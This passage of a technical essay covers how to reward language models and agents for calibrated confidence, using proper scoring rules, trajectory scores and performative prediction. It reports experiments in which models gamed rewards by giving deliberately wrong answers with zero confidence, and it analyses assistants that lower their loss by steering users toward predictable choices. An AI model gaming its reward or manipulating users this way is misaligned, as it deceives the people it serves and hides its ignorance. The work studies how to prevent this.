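The best confidence to state is therefore q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, a model that states its confidence honestly gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

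### Why a strictly proper score is not enough

With the logarithmic score in place of squared error, an honest model expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Suppose the calendar assistant has to propose a time for the supplier call, and its reward depends on whether the time suits the user.

| Proposed time | Chance that it suits her | Expected reward, squared error | Expected reward, logarithmic score |
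|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| Thursday, 5 p.m. | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Sunday, 3 a.m. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic score, the assistant does best by proposing 3 a.m. on Sunday and stating a confidence of zero. The same is true whenever its best proposal has less than about a 65% chance of suiting her. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so an honest report earns the best expected score for a given event, but this doesn't ensure that the agent will choose a useful event to report on.

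More generally, let λ (lambda) be the reward for a right answer and H(p) the self-estimated loss, the arch from the first section. An honest model's expected score is λp − H(p), which never falls as p rises if the slope of the arch, H′(p), never exceeds λ. For squared error the slope is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a reward of 1 is just enough. For logarithmic loss the slope is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite reward is enough.

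A large λ makes the problem small, though. At λ = 10, a surely wrong answer scores higher on average than an honest attempt only if the attempt has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. Squared error also fails if its weight is too high. With the penalty doubled and λ still at 1, an honest model's expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative for every p between 0 and one half.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) state the condition for any pair of rewards in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A model that states confidence q receives f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one. If the pair is proper, the slope of an honest model's expected reward, as a function of its probability p of being right, is f(p) − g(p). This slope is smallest when p is near zero, so the expected reward never falls as p rises if a right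 answer given with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer given with the same confidence.

Damani and colleagues describe suitable scores as bounded, but this condition also allows some unbounded penalties. One of the schemes that Tan and colleagues tested is

f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q).

A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.99 scores about −3.6, and the penalty grows without limit as q approaches 1. Even so, a model that honestly states its probability p of being right has an expected score of p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as p does. The ordinary logarithmic score fails because it also has an unlimited penalty for right answers given with low confidence, so attempting a hard question is risky.

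This scheme penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Under squared error, both lower it by 0.04. In experiments, Tan and colleagues found that models tended to show the bias their reward favoured.

Apart from constants, every reward that meets the condition can be built from a simple quiz. A quiz with threshold t gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only if p is above t. Suppose the model takes a quiz at every threshold and answers those with thresholds below its stated confidence. Weighting all thresholds equally produces the unbounded scheme above, and weighting them by 2(1 − t) produces the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

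### Do models learn to answer wrongly?

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic score on a task where good answers are rare. A model received up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never correct, and state zero confidence. After training on 10,000 examples with the squared-error reward, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to answer −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

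The same reward did little harm on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for squared error, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate wrong answers. They think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompt may also matter, because in the first task it mentioned the option of answering −1 with zero confidence, while on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover such an answer itself. Tan and colleagues did find models deliberately answering some questions wrongly in practical datasets under rewards that fail the condition, but rewards that meet it were resistant to this.

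Damani and colleagues took a model that already answered well and trained it on squared error alone, with no reward for correctness. It began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% when they let the squared-error reward change only the model's analysis of its uncertainty and its stated confidence.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

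In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with only one and a third with neither, so the model had to detect missing evidence. It wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence.

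The researchers then tested it on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. To measure expected calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: squared error | HotpotQA: calibration error | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: calibration error |
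|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model trained to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. Much of the gain came from lowering confidence generally, since the model rewarded only for correctness stated a confidence above 0.9 for almost every answer. If the model trained with the combined reward had stated 0.62 every time, its squared error would have been about 0.235. Its actual error of 0.21 is only about a tenth lower.

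The calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions was the lowest of the methods tested but still large. Averages over datasets can also hide cases where a model looks well calibrated by chance. The model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because its usual confidence of 85–100% happened to match its accuracy of about 90%.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. Accuracy on mathematics was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for the correctness reward, and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.25 and accuracy from 52.5% to 50.9%. A version first trained on examples of uncertainty analysis had the lowest calibration error on other subjects, 0.18, but its accuracy there dropped to 43.8%. It often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding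 one line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

Changing the reward was much more effective than asking a model to reflect on its uncertainty. Asking for reflection lowered the HotpotQA calibration error of the model rewarded only for correctness from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis. The benefit of the combined reward depended on the starting model. It reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

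### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

The two goals are guaranteed to be compatible for a model that has reached the best possible policy, but Ma and colleagues argue that they conflict during training, before the model gets there. Their proof assumes that the model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right. Making its right answers more likely then also makes its confident answers more likely, which raises an average confidence that is already too high.

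They therefore reward the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the stated confidence only for calibration. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained this way was as accurate as with the ordinary correctness reward and 4.3% more accurate than with the combined reward. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128. Separating the rewards also removes the incentive to give wrong answers, whichever scoring rule is used, because the confidence reward no longer affects the choice of answer.

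Damani and colleagues got a different result when they trained only a finished model's analysis and confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for joint training. They suggest that the finished model was a poor starting point, or that learning both tasks together helps. The experiments used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them which approach is better. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combined reward and adds confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

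In *SanSi* (2026), a model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options, so it cannot choose which event to judge. Training samples options from those probabilities and rewards each sampled option with its correctness minus the probability the model gave it. On average, this changes the model in the direction that reduces squared error over the whole list. Over three training runs, the calibration errors were 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, and accuracy was similar. A calendar assistant that only chooses between "accept" and "decline" could use this method, but one that proposes meeting times has too many possible answers to list.

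### Confidence at every step of a task

An agent may need to state its confidence several times during a longer task. Suppose the calendar assistant is arranging a team dinner and puts the chance of it going ahead at 0.5. After the first colleague replies, the correct probability becomes either 0.7 or 0.3, each equally likely. The user needs an accurate figure both before and after the reply, since she may want to take over before the assistant books a restaurant.

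Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a score for the whole series of forecasts. Let F₁, F₂, … be the forecasts that the task will eventually succeed, and let Y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Their Trajectory Proper Score is

w₁ × S(F₁, Y) + w₂ × S(F₂, Y) + …,

where S is a strictly proper score and the weights w are positive and fixed in advance. At each step, the agent's best forecast is the probability of success given everything that has happened so far. A wrong forecast at one step can't be offset at another, so only a series that is honest throughout gets the best expected score. By default, Raghu and colleagues give more weight to early steps, where a bad forecast can affect more of what follows.

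Some evaluations reduce the series to one number, such as its average or lowest value, and then score that number. This can make dishonest forecasts look better. The table gives expected squared errors for the team dinner, adapted from examples by Raghu and colleagues.

| Forecasts at the two steps | Error of the average forecast | Error of the lowest forecast | Error of the last forecast | Mean of the errors at both steps |
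|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Exaggerated: 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inflated start: 1, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Scoring the average favours the exaggerated series, because its second forecast corrects for the first. Scoring the lowest value favours the series with the inflated start, and scoring only the last value gives that series the same score as the honest one. The last column shows the trajectory score with equal weights, written as a loss, and the honest series has the lowest loss.

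As the first section described, binned calibration error can be zero for a constant forecast at the average success rate, even though that forecast carries no information about individual tasks. Ranking measures have the opposite weakness because they ignore calibration. The most common one, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so if every forecast is 0.6 or 0.7, raising them to 0.98 and 0.99 respectively doesn't change it. But an assistant that acts only when its forecast is above 0.8 would go from never acting to always acting.

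Raghu and colleagues tested how much this matters with Gemma 4 31B, a language model, on 201 conversational tasks from Tau2-Bench. Most of the model's stated confidences were 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They corrected these with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success. AUROC changed by only 0.010, but the trajectory score, which is based on the logarithmic score, improved by 5.67, from far below that of a constant forecast to 0.008 above it.

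Correcting the scale therefore removed a severe error, but the corrected forecasts contained almost no information about which tasks would succeed. Much of the measured improvement comes from using the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises near-certain forecasts of success for tasks that fail.

An evaluator must also decide how to score tasks that run out of time. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, 163 of the 308 attempts analysed finished and 145 reached the step limit. The unfinished attempts lasted about three times as long, but the model's average confidence was almost the same in both groups, so its confidence did not reflect the difficulty. Raghu and colleagues derive an exact score that weights each unfinished attempt by its chance of eventual success. When they lacked an estimate of that chance, they counted unfinished attempts as failures. This raised the average score from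 −0.816 to −0.657, but only because low forecasts score well when the evaluator assumes failure. Counting unfinished attempts as failures also makes the best forecast the chance of succeeding within the limit, rather than the chance of eventual success.

The theorem takes the agent's actions as given. If the trajectory score were the only training reward, deliberate failure would be a problem again, because an assistant could make sure the dinner never happens and forecast 0 throughout. Adding a reward of 1 for success helps if the score is squared error and the weights sum to 1. For any series of forecasts, the total reward is then at least as high for success as for failure, and the difference is twice the weighted average of the forecasts.

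### Confidence about facts and about people

Most research on language models' confidence concerns facts or the model's own abilities. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) tested 11 models on reasoning tasks. The models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a nearly constant level of confidence, which would produce this pattern. Average stated confidence stayed between 67% and 86% in every condition. On MovieLens, a film dataset, the models were underconfident, since more than 97% of the films they recommended were in the catalogue. This confidence was about whether an item exists, not whether the user would like it.

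*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's.

In *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Krishnan and Fradkin had six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, forecast their own success on 93 programming tasks. The models each solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average stated confidence ranged from 61% to 93%. Showing each model a summary of its past record improved its Brier score but hardly helped in choosing a model for each task, because the forecasts still didn't show which tasks a particular model would solve.

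Uncertainty about a user differs from uncertainty about a fact. A model that assigns 70% confidence to a historical date lacks information it could look up, so its low confidence is a reason to search. A model that gives a user a 70% chance of accepting an invitation may already have all the information that could help, and its low confidence may instead be a reason to ask her.

The difference also affects training. Ma and colleagues estimate how hard a question is from the share of right answers among several attempts by the model. This share is informative for a mathematics problem, because the attempts differ. But a user answers an invitation only once, so if the model predicts "accept" every time, its attempts are all right or all wrong, even if she accepts 70% of such invitations. The share is then no more informative than a single outcome. Tan and colleagues describe the calibration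 reward in that method as an absolute difference, which is not proper. With shares of only 0 or 1, it would favour a stated confidence of 1 for this user, the same exaggeration that absolute error produced in the first section.

In *SYN-DIGITS* (2026), a paper on simulated survey respondents called digital twins, "calibration" means correcting the simulated answers afterwards so that they better match people's answers. A simulation can be well calibrated in this sense without stating any confidence.

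### Predicting what newspaper readers like

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, measured calibration for predictions of individual people's choices. On the Luxembourgish news site RTL.lu, registered readers can like or dislike each other's comments. The researchers gave a language model 3 to 72 of a reader's earlier reactions, along with the comments, and had it predict the next reaction. The test covered 13,759 reactions by 783 readers, none of whom appeared in the training data.

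The researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its two possible outputs, 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike, rather than asking it to state its confidence in words. They compared the model with a simple baseline whose forecast was the share of likes among the reader's earlier reactions.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.248 | 0.064 |
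| Ministral 3, 3 billion parameters | 49.1% | 0.281 | 0.165 |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion parameters | 53.6% | 0.294 | 0.200 |
| The 3-billion model after training on the task | 70.9% | 0.188 | 0.009 |
| The 8-billion model after training on the task | 75.8% | 0.162 | 0.006 |

Without training on the task, both models had a higher squared error than a constant forecast of one half, which scores 0.25. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated. Its average confidence was 0.72 when it was wrong and 0.75 when it was right. Longer histories made it more accurate but less confident. After training, accuracy and confidence both rose as histories grew longer.

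The baseline is weak, however. After three likes in a row, it forecasts a like with certainty. About 61% of the reactions in the dataset were likes, and if the test readers were typical, a constant forecast of 0.61 would have had a squared error of about 0.238, lower than the baseline's. The trained 8-billion-parameter model's error is still about a third lower than that, so it learned something about how readers' reactions depend on the comments and their own histories.

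The training data for the task were 57,185 reactions by 3,247 other readers. Such training usually minimises logarithmic loss on the recorded outputs. Here that can't encourage deliberate mistakes, because the data determine which reaction the model has to predict. This may explain why calibration and accuracy improved together without any special reward for confidence.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model, was 68.7% accurate without training on the task, which was better than the untrained Ministral models but worse than both trained ones. Its interface did not provide the probabilities needed to measure its calibration in the same way.

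Schwager and colleagues caution that their results come from one family of models and one website. The model saw only comments the reader had reacted to, so it never had to predict whether she would react. They warn that accurate confidence makes a system more attractive for profiling and targeting people, and a system that acts on its forecasts might also influence the choices it predicts.

The main gap in the evidence for an assistant that serves one user is that the calibration error is calculated across all readers together, so errors about one reader can cancel errors about another. The 783 test readers averaged about 18 reactions each, too few to measure calibration reliably for any one of them.

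## A user who reacts to the forecast

Suppose the calendar assistant starts showing its forecasts, and the user sees "90% likely to accept" above an invitation before she answers it. Seeing the number may change her answer. A forecast that influences the event it describes is called a performative prediction, a term that computer scientists introduced in 2020. The quadcopter's model left out such effects by assuming that walkers do not react to the robot. The next section covers a different effect, in which an agent's report changes what the agent is allowed to do.

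The classical theory of proper scoring rules excludes performative predictions, which influence the events they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that forecasters have no such influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence events and still be correct.

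Let f(p) be the probability that the user accepts after she sees the forecast p. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means that she accepts with the probability it states. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty, since any other forecast gives the user the wrong probability. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists, because f(p) is at least p when p is 0 and at most p when p is 1, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1.

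### How influence lowers the loss

Suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The expected squared loss of a forecast p is

f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The honest forecast therefore has an expected loss of 0.24. The loss keeps falling as the forecast rises, to a minimum of 0.2 at a forecast of 1, even though the user then accepts only 80% of the time.

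| Forecast she sees | Chance that she accepts | Unpredictability, f(1 − f) | Error, (p − f)² | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The two middle columns are the two parts of the squared loss from the first section. An assistant that cannot influence the user can reduce only the error, but this one can also make her more predictable. Raising the forecast from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.04 of error and removes 0.08 of unpredictability, so the loss falls because the assistant influences her, not because it knows her better.

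Trust weights computed from such losses can favour the wrong model. Suppose one model always forecasts 0.6 and another always forecasts 1, and the assistant displays the first model's forecast on 100 invitations and the second's on another 100.

| Invitations | Total loss of the 0.6 model | Total loss of the model that forecasts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on which she saw 0.6 | 24 | 40 |
| 100 on which she saw 1 | 20 | 20 |

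If the assistant scores each model only on the invitations where it displayed that model's forecast, the totals are 24 and 20. With η = 2, exponential weights then favour the exaggerating model by about 3,000 to 1. If it scores both models on all 200 invitations, the totals are 44 and 60, and the weights overwhelmingly favour the honest model. Both models are then scored against the same answer from the user on each invitation, so neither gains an advantage from having made her more predictable.

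A calibration test would expose the exaggeration in this example, since only 80% of the forecasts of 100% come true. But it doesn't help with a user who defers completely, so that f(p) = p, because every forecast is then honest. An assistant that always forecasts 1 has a loss of zero, expects a loss of zero and passes every calibration test, yet it may be unable to predict what she would do without a forecast.

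### How far the best forecast can be from an honest one

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function that has this probability as its only fixed point and gives some other forecast a better expected score. This is true even if we consider only users whose acceptance probability always changes by less than the forecast does.

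Such cases are also typical. The formula from the section on self-estimated error gives the expected loss as

H(p) + (f(p) − p) × H′(p),

where H is the arch of self-estimated losses. The slope of this expression in p is

f′(p) × H′(p) + (f(p) − p) × H″(p),

where f′ measures how strongly the user reacts to a small change in the forecast, and H″ how sharply the arch bends. At an honest forecast the second term is zero. The first is zero only if the user ignores small changes there or the forecast is at the top of the arch, which for squared error is one half. Otherwise the assistant can lower its loss by moving away from the honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if nature draws a smooth reaction function at random from a broad family, an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being the best one.

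Setting the slope to zero also shows how large the dishonesty can be. At the best-scoring forecast,

distance between p and f(p) ≤ (strength of the reaction) × (slope of the arch) / (bend of the arch),

with every quantity taken as positive. For squared error the right-hand side is the strength of the reaction times the distance between the forecast and one half. If the user's reaction has a slope of 0.5, the gap is at most 0.25. In the example it is 0.2. When L, the steepest slope of the reaction, is below 1, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the fixed point has the same bound divided by 1 − L. This gives 0.5 for the example, where the actual distance is 0.4.

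The bound shrinks if the user reacts less, or if the arch bends sharply relative to its slope. A designer can make the bend sharper by using an exponential rule. If H(p) is −exp(50p), the ratio of slope to bend is 1/50 everywhere, and the gap for this user is at most 0.01. The best forecast is then 0.62, and she accepts 61% of the time in response.

To achieve this honesty, the exponential rule penalizes a small error about 4,000 times as much near a probability of two-thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an AI system trained this way may predict much worse near one half, and they prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has the same kind of imbalance. With three or more possible answers, such as "accept", "decline" and "another time", no proper rule can make the guarantee arbitrarily tight. For weak reactions, any proper rule must allow an error at least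 proportional to the strength of the reaction.

They also ran a simulation with squared error as the scoring rule, five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear reaction functions. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 from the fixed point. Errors of this size can therefore arise without unusual reaction functions, but the simulation used no data on how strongly people react to forecasts.

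### When there is no honest forecast, or several

A reaction function with jumps may have no fixed point. In the talk *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, Boeken (2026) gives the example of an epidemic that has an 80% chance of causing many infections if the authorities do nothing and a 25% chance if they intervene. They intervene whenever the published forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% therefore lowers the probability to 25%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%, so no forecast is correct.

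The forecaster can avoid this by publishing one probability for each response: 80% without an intervention and 25% with one. Both remain correct whatever the authorities decide. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several emission scenarios. Boeken and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows only which variables influence which. They prove that this knowledge guarantees that a correct forecast exists if and only if the stated conditions account for all of the forecast's influence on the outcome.

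This condition is hard for the calendar assistant to meet. It might state a 70% chance that the user accepts if she reads the agenda and a 40% chance if she doesn't. This keeps the forecast from influencing whether she reads the agenda, but the numbers may still affect her answer directly by acting as a suggestion.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster doesn't need such conditions if it randomises. It runs an online calibration algorithm on n cases, keeps the n forecasting functions the algorithm produces, and picks one at random for each new case. The calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if the reaction has jumps. In the epidemic example, the forecaster could announce 50% five times out of eleven and 51% the other six. There would then be many infections about half the time. Neither announcement is correct by itself, but a calibration test that varies smoothly with the forecast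 can hardly distinguish 50% from 51%.

Perdomo also proves that calibrated forecasts can have the highest loss of all available forecasts. For a user with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the only calibrated forecast is 0.5, which has an expected squared loss of 0.25. A forecast of 1 makes her accept 90% of the time and a forecast of 0 makes her decline 90% of the time, so each has a loss of only 0.10. Perdomo takes this as a reason not to aim for calibration alone, because a forecaster can predict better by steering people. For judging a user model, though, the higher loss is more informative, because it shows that the model cannot predict which invitations she will accept, and steering her would hide this.

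A reaction function may also have several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, where the reaction function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, 0.09, so the system scores no better by choosing 10%, the forecast that makes a run less likely.

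In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to letting a forecaster choose between such answers at all, since a capable system could use the choice to pursue its own aims. The forecaster would instead report an interval determined by a rule. One end is the baseline, which is the probability of the event without a forecast. The other is the fixed point reached by applying f repeatedly, starting from the baseline. If the calendar user accepts 40% of invitations without seeing a forecast, the sequence for f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p is 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and so on towards 0.6, so the assistant reports "40% to 60%".

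Heitzig proves that this interval is self-consistent if f is continuous and never decreases, and if people's reaction to an interval lies within the range of their reactions to the numbers in it. The second condition can fail when vague forecasts unsettle people. The interval leaves out fixed points that the sequence never reaches, and Heitzig offers a wider alternative that includes them all. Both versions require the forecaster to estimate how people would react to forecasts it has never made, and Heitzig leaves open how to do this.

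### Separating influence from accuracy

The calendar assistant can remove its influence by recording a forecast without displaying it. For a user who accepts 40% of invitations when she sees no forecast, the best hidden forecast is 0.4 under any strictly proper loss. The assistant could hide its forecasts on a random sample of invitations and update its trust weights only from those. It would then measure how well each model predicts what she does without seeing a forecast, even if she follows every forecast she sees.

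The drawback is that hidden forecasts are not correct for a user who reads them. If the assistant displays 0.4, she accepts 50% of the time. Heitzig objects that an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes a situation the reader is never in. This matters a great deal if she wants the forecast for her own planning, but little if the assistant uses it only to decide whether to accept without asking, because then she never sees the number.

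An assistant that displays its forecasts can learn from past answers as if the forecasts had no effect on them. If it starts by displaying 1 and then always displays the acceptance rate that its last forecast produced, its forecasts are 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on, approaching the honest forecast of 0.6, which equals the acceptance rate it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several ordinary procedures lead to such fixed points or close to them, including suitable forms of gradient descent and prediction markets in which each trader has little weight. If there are several fixed points, the one the assistant reaches depends on where it starts.

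Steering therefore requires something that selects forecasts by their loss after the user has reacted to them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways such selection could happen unintentionally. For instance, a system may search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers may train several systems and keep the ones that perform best in use.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that forbids such selection. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own published answers, but those effects never serve as a training signal. The design also bars developers from using errors measured after deployment to choose between saved versions of the model. Separate code chooses which fixed point to publish, using explicit criteria that people can audit. If no fixed point exists, the code can publish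 a forecast that comes close to being one. Bengio and colleagues support the design with a mathematical argument that rests on assumptions about training, and they specify some parts of the design only as requirements.

Boeken and colleagues instead change what the score measures. They estimate the error column of the first table and leave out the unpredictability. If the user accepts a share a of n comparable invitations that displayed the forecast p, the estimate is

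(a − p)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in a. On average the result is 0.04 for a forecast of 1 and zero for the honest 0.6, so the assistant gains nothing by making the user more predictable. The calculation needs at least two comparable invitations with the same forecast, and preferably many more, because small samples give noisy estimates. It also can't detect ignorance about a user who defers completely, because every forecast is honest for her and gives an average result of zero.

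### Forecasts that guide a choice

An assistant may also influence which event happens. Suppose two meetings clash, and the user will attend the one the assistant says she is more likely to find useful. The true probability that she will find it useful is 0.5 for a workshop and 0.25 for a sales demonstration. If the assistant reports both honestly, she attends the workshop and the assistant's expected squared loss is 0.25. If it reports 0.2 for the workshop and 0.25 for the demonstration, she attends the demonstration and its expected loss is about 0.19. Because she skips the workshop, nobody tests the false forecast about it, so the assistant lowers its expected loss by steering her to the more predictable meeting.

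The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010). They also proved, as Hudson explains, that if a person always takes the option with the most attractive forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can ensure both that a single forecaster is honest about the best option and that the person takes it. Boeken and colleagues prove a related result that covers more ways forecasts can affect choices. Forecasting each option separately guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but the usual scoring rules still fail to reward it.

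#### Decision scoring rules

A decision scoring rule can avoid the impossibility by using the user's preferences. In the simplest version, which Oesterheld and Conitzer studied in 2020, the assistant's score is the value of the result to the user, which here is 1 if the meeting was useful and 0 if it wasn't. The assistant expects a score of 0.5 if she chooses the workshop and 0.25 if she chooses the demonstration, so it has no reason to mislead her about which is better. But forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would get the same score as the honest ones, because she would still choose the workshop.

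Boeken and colleagues correct this by adding a small reward for accuracy. Suppose the assistant also receives 0.2 times (1 − squared error).

| Forecasts for workshop and demonstration | Meeting she attends | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | workshop | 0.65 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | workshop | 0.62 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | demonstration | 0.41 |

The multiplier has to be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two options, here 0.25, or the assistant might again gain by steering her to an option that is easier to forecast. The designer therefore needs a numerical measure of what she values and a lower limit on that difference. The rule also gives the assistant no strict incentive to be accurate about the meeting she doesn't attend.

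She could provide that reason by sometimes choosing at random and giving extra weight to the scores of options she rarely takes. Chen and colleagues proposed this in 2011. Hudson replies that people often can't commit to taking a bad option at random, and that a machine-learning system needs a huge amount of training data if some options have tiny probabilities.

#### Joint scoring

Hudson keeps the scoring rule symmetric and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster's score is the other's loss minus its own, so the two scores always add up to zero. For each option, the user relies on the more favourable of the two forecasts, then chooses the best option by those forecasts.

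| Forecaster A: workshop, demonstration | Forecaster B: workshop, demonstration | Meeting she attends | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | workshop | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | demonstration | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | workshop | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.25 | demonstration | −0.30 | 0.30 |

In the second row both forecasters understate the value of the workshop, but either can gain 0.09 by reporting the truth, as B does in the third. A forecaster that overstates the demonstration loses to an honest rival, as in the last row. Neither gains an advantage by steering her to a more predictable meeting, because that lowers both forecasters' losses equally. In an equilibrium, neither forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium she takes the best option and both forecasters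 are honest about it, and that a symmetric rule can achieve this only if it is zero-sum.

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Two user models trained on the same calendar may share a mistake, in which case neither will expose it. The equilibrium also allows some false forecasts about options the user doesn't choose. Hudson can extend strict honesty to more options if the user randomises among them, but she must be willing to take any of them.

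Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training let a forecasting model improve its score by influencing a simulated user's choices. With ordinary scoring, the model became very accurate about the actions the user chose. But its accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit soon stopped growing. With joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the user's benefit kept rising.

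In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the user. Joint scoring against an identical copy worked about as well as training that left out the forecast's effect on the user's choice, as expected, since the two procedures adjust the model in nearly the same way. Joint scoring between two slightly different versions of the model reduced steering faster and further. Hudson suspects that this led the user to try a wider range of actions, but did not test this explanation.

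Hudson prefers joint scoring to decision scoring rules because people find it hard to put their preferences into numbers. A result might also change what the user values or her ability to report it honestly, and she may want the probabilities for their own sake. But a decision scoring rule does not require her to describe all her preferences in advance, since she can rate each meeting after attending it. She can also still compare the forecasts and choose for herself. If the forecasts cover many possible results, she may judge one actual result more reliably than a long list of probabilities. Joint scoring rewards forecasters for accuracy without checking whether she understood the forecasts.

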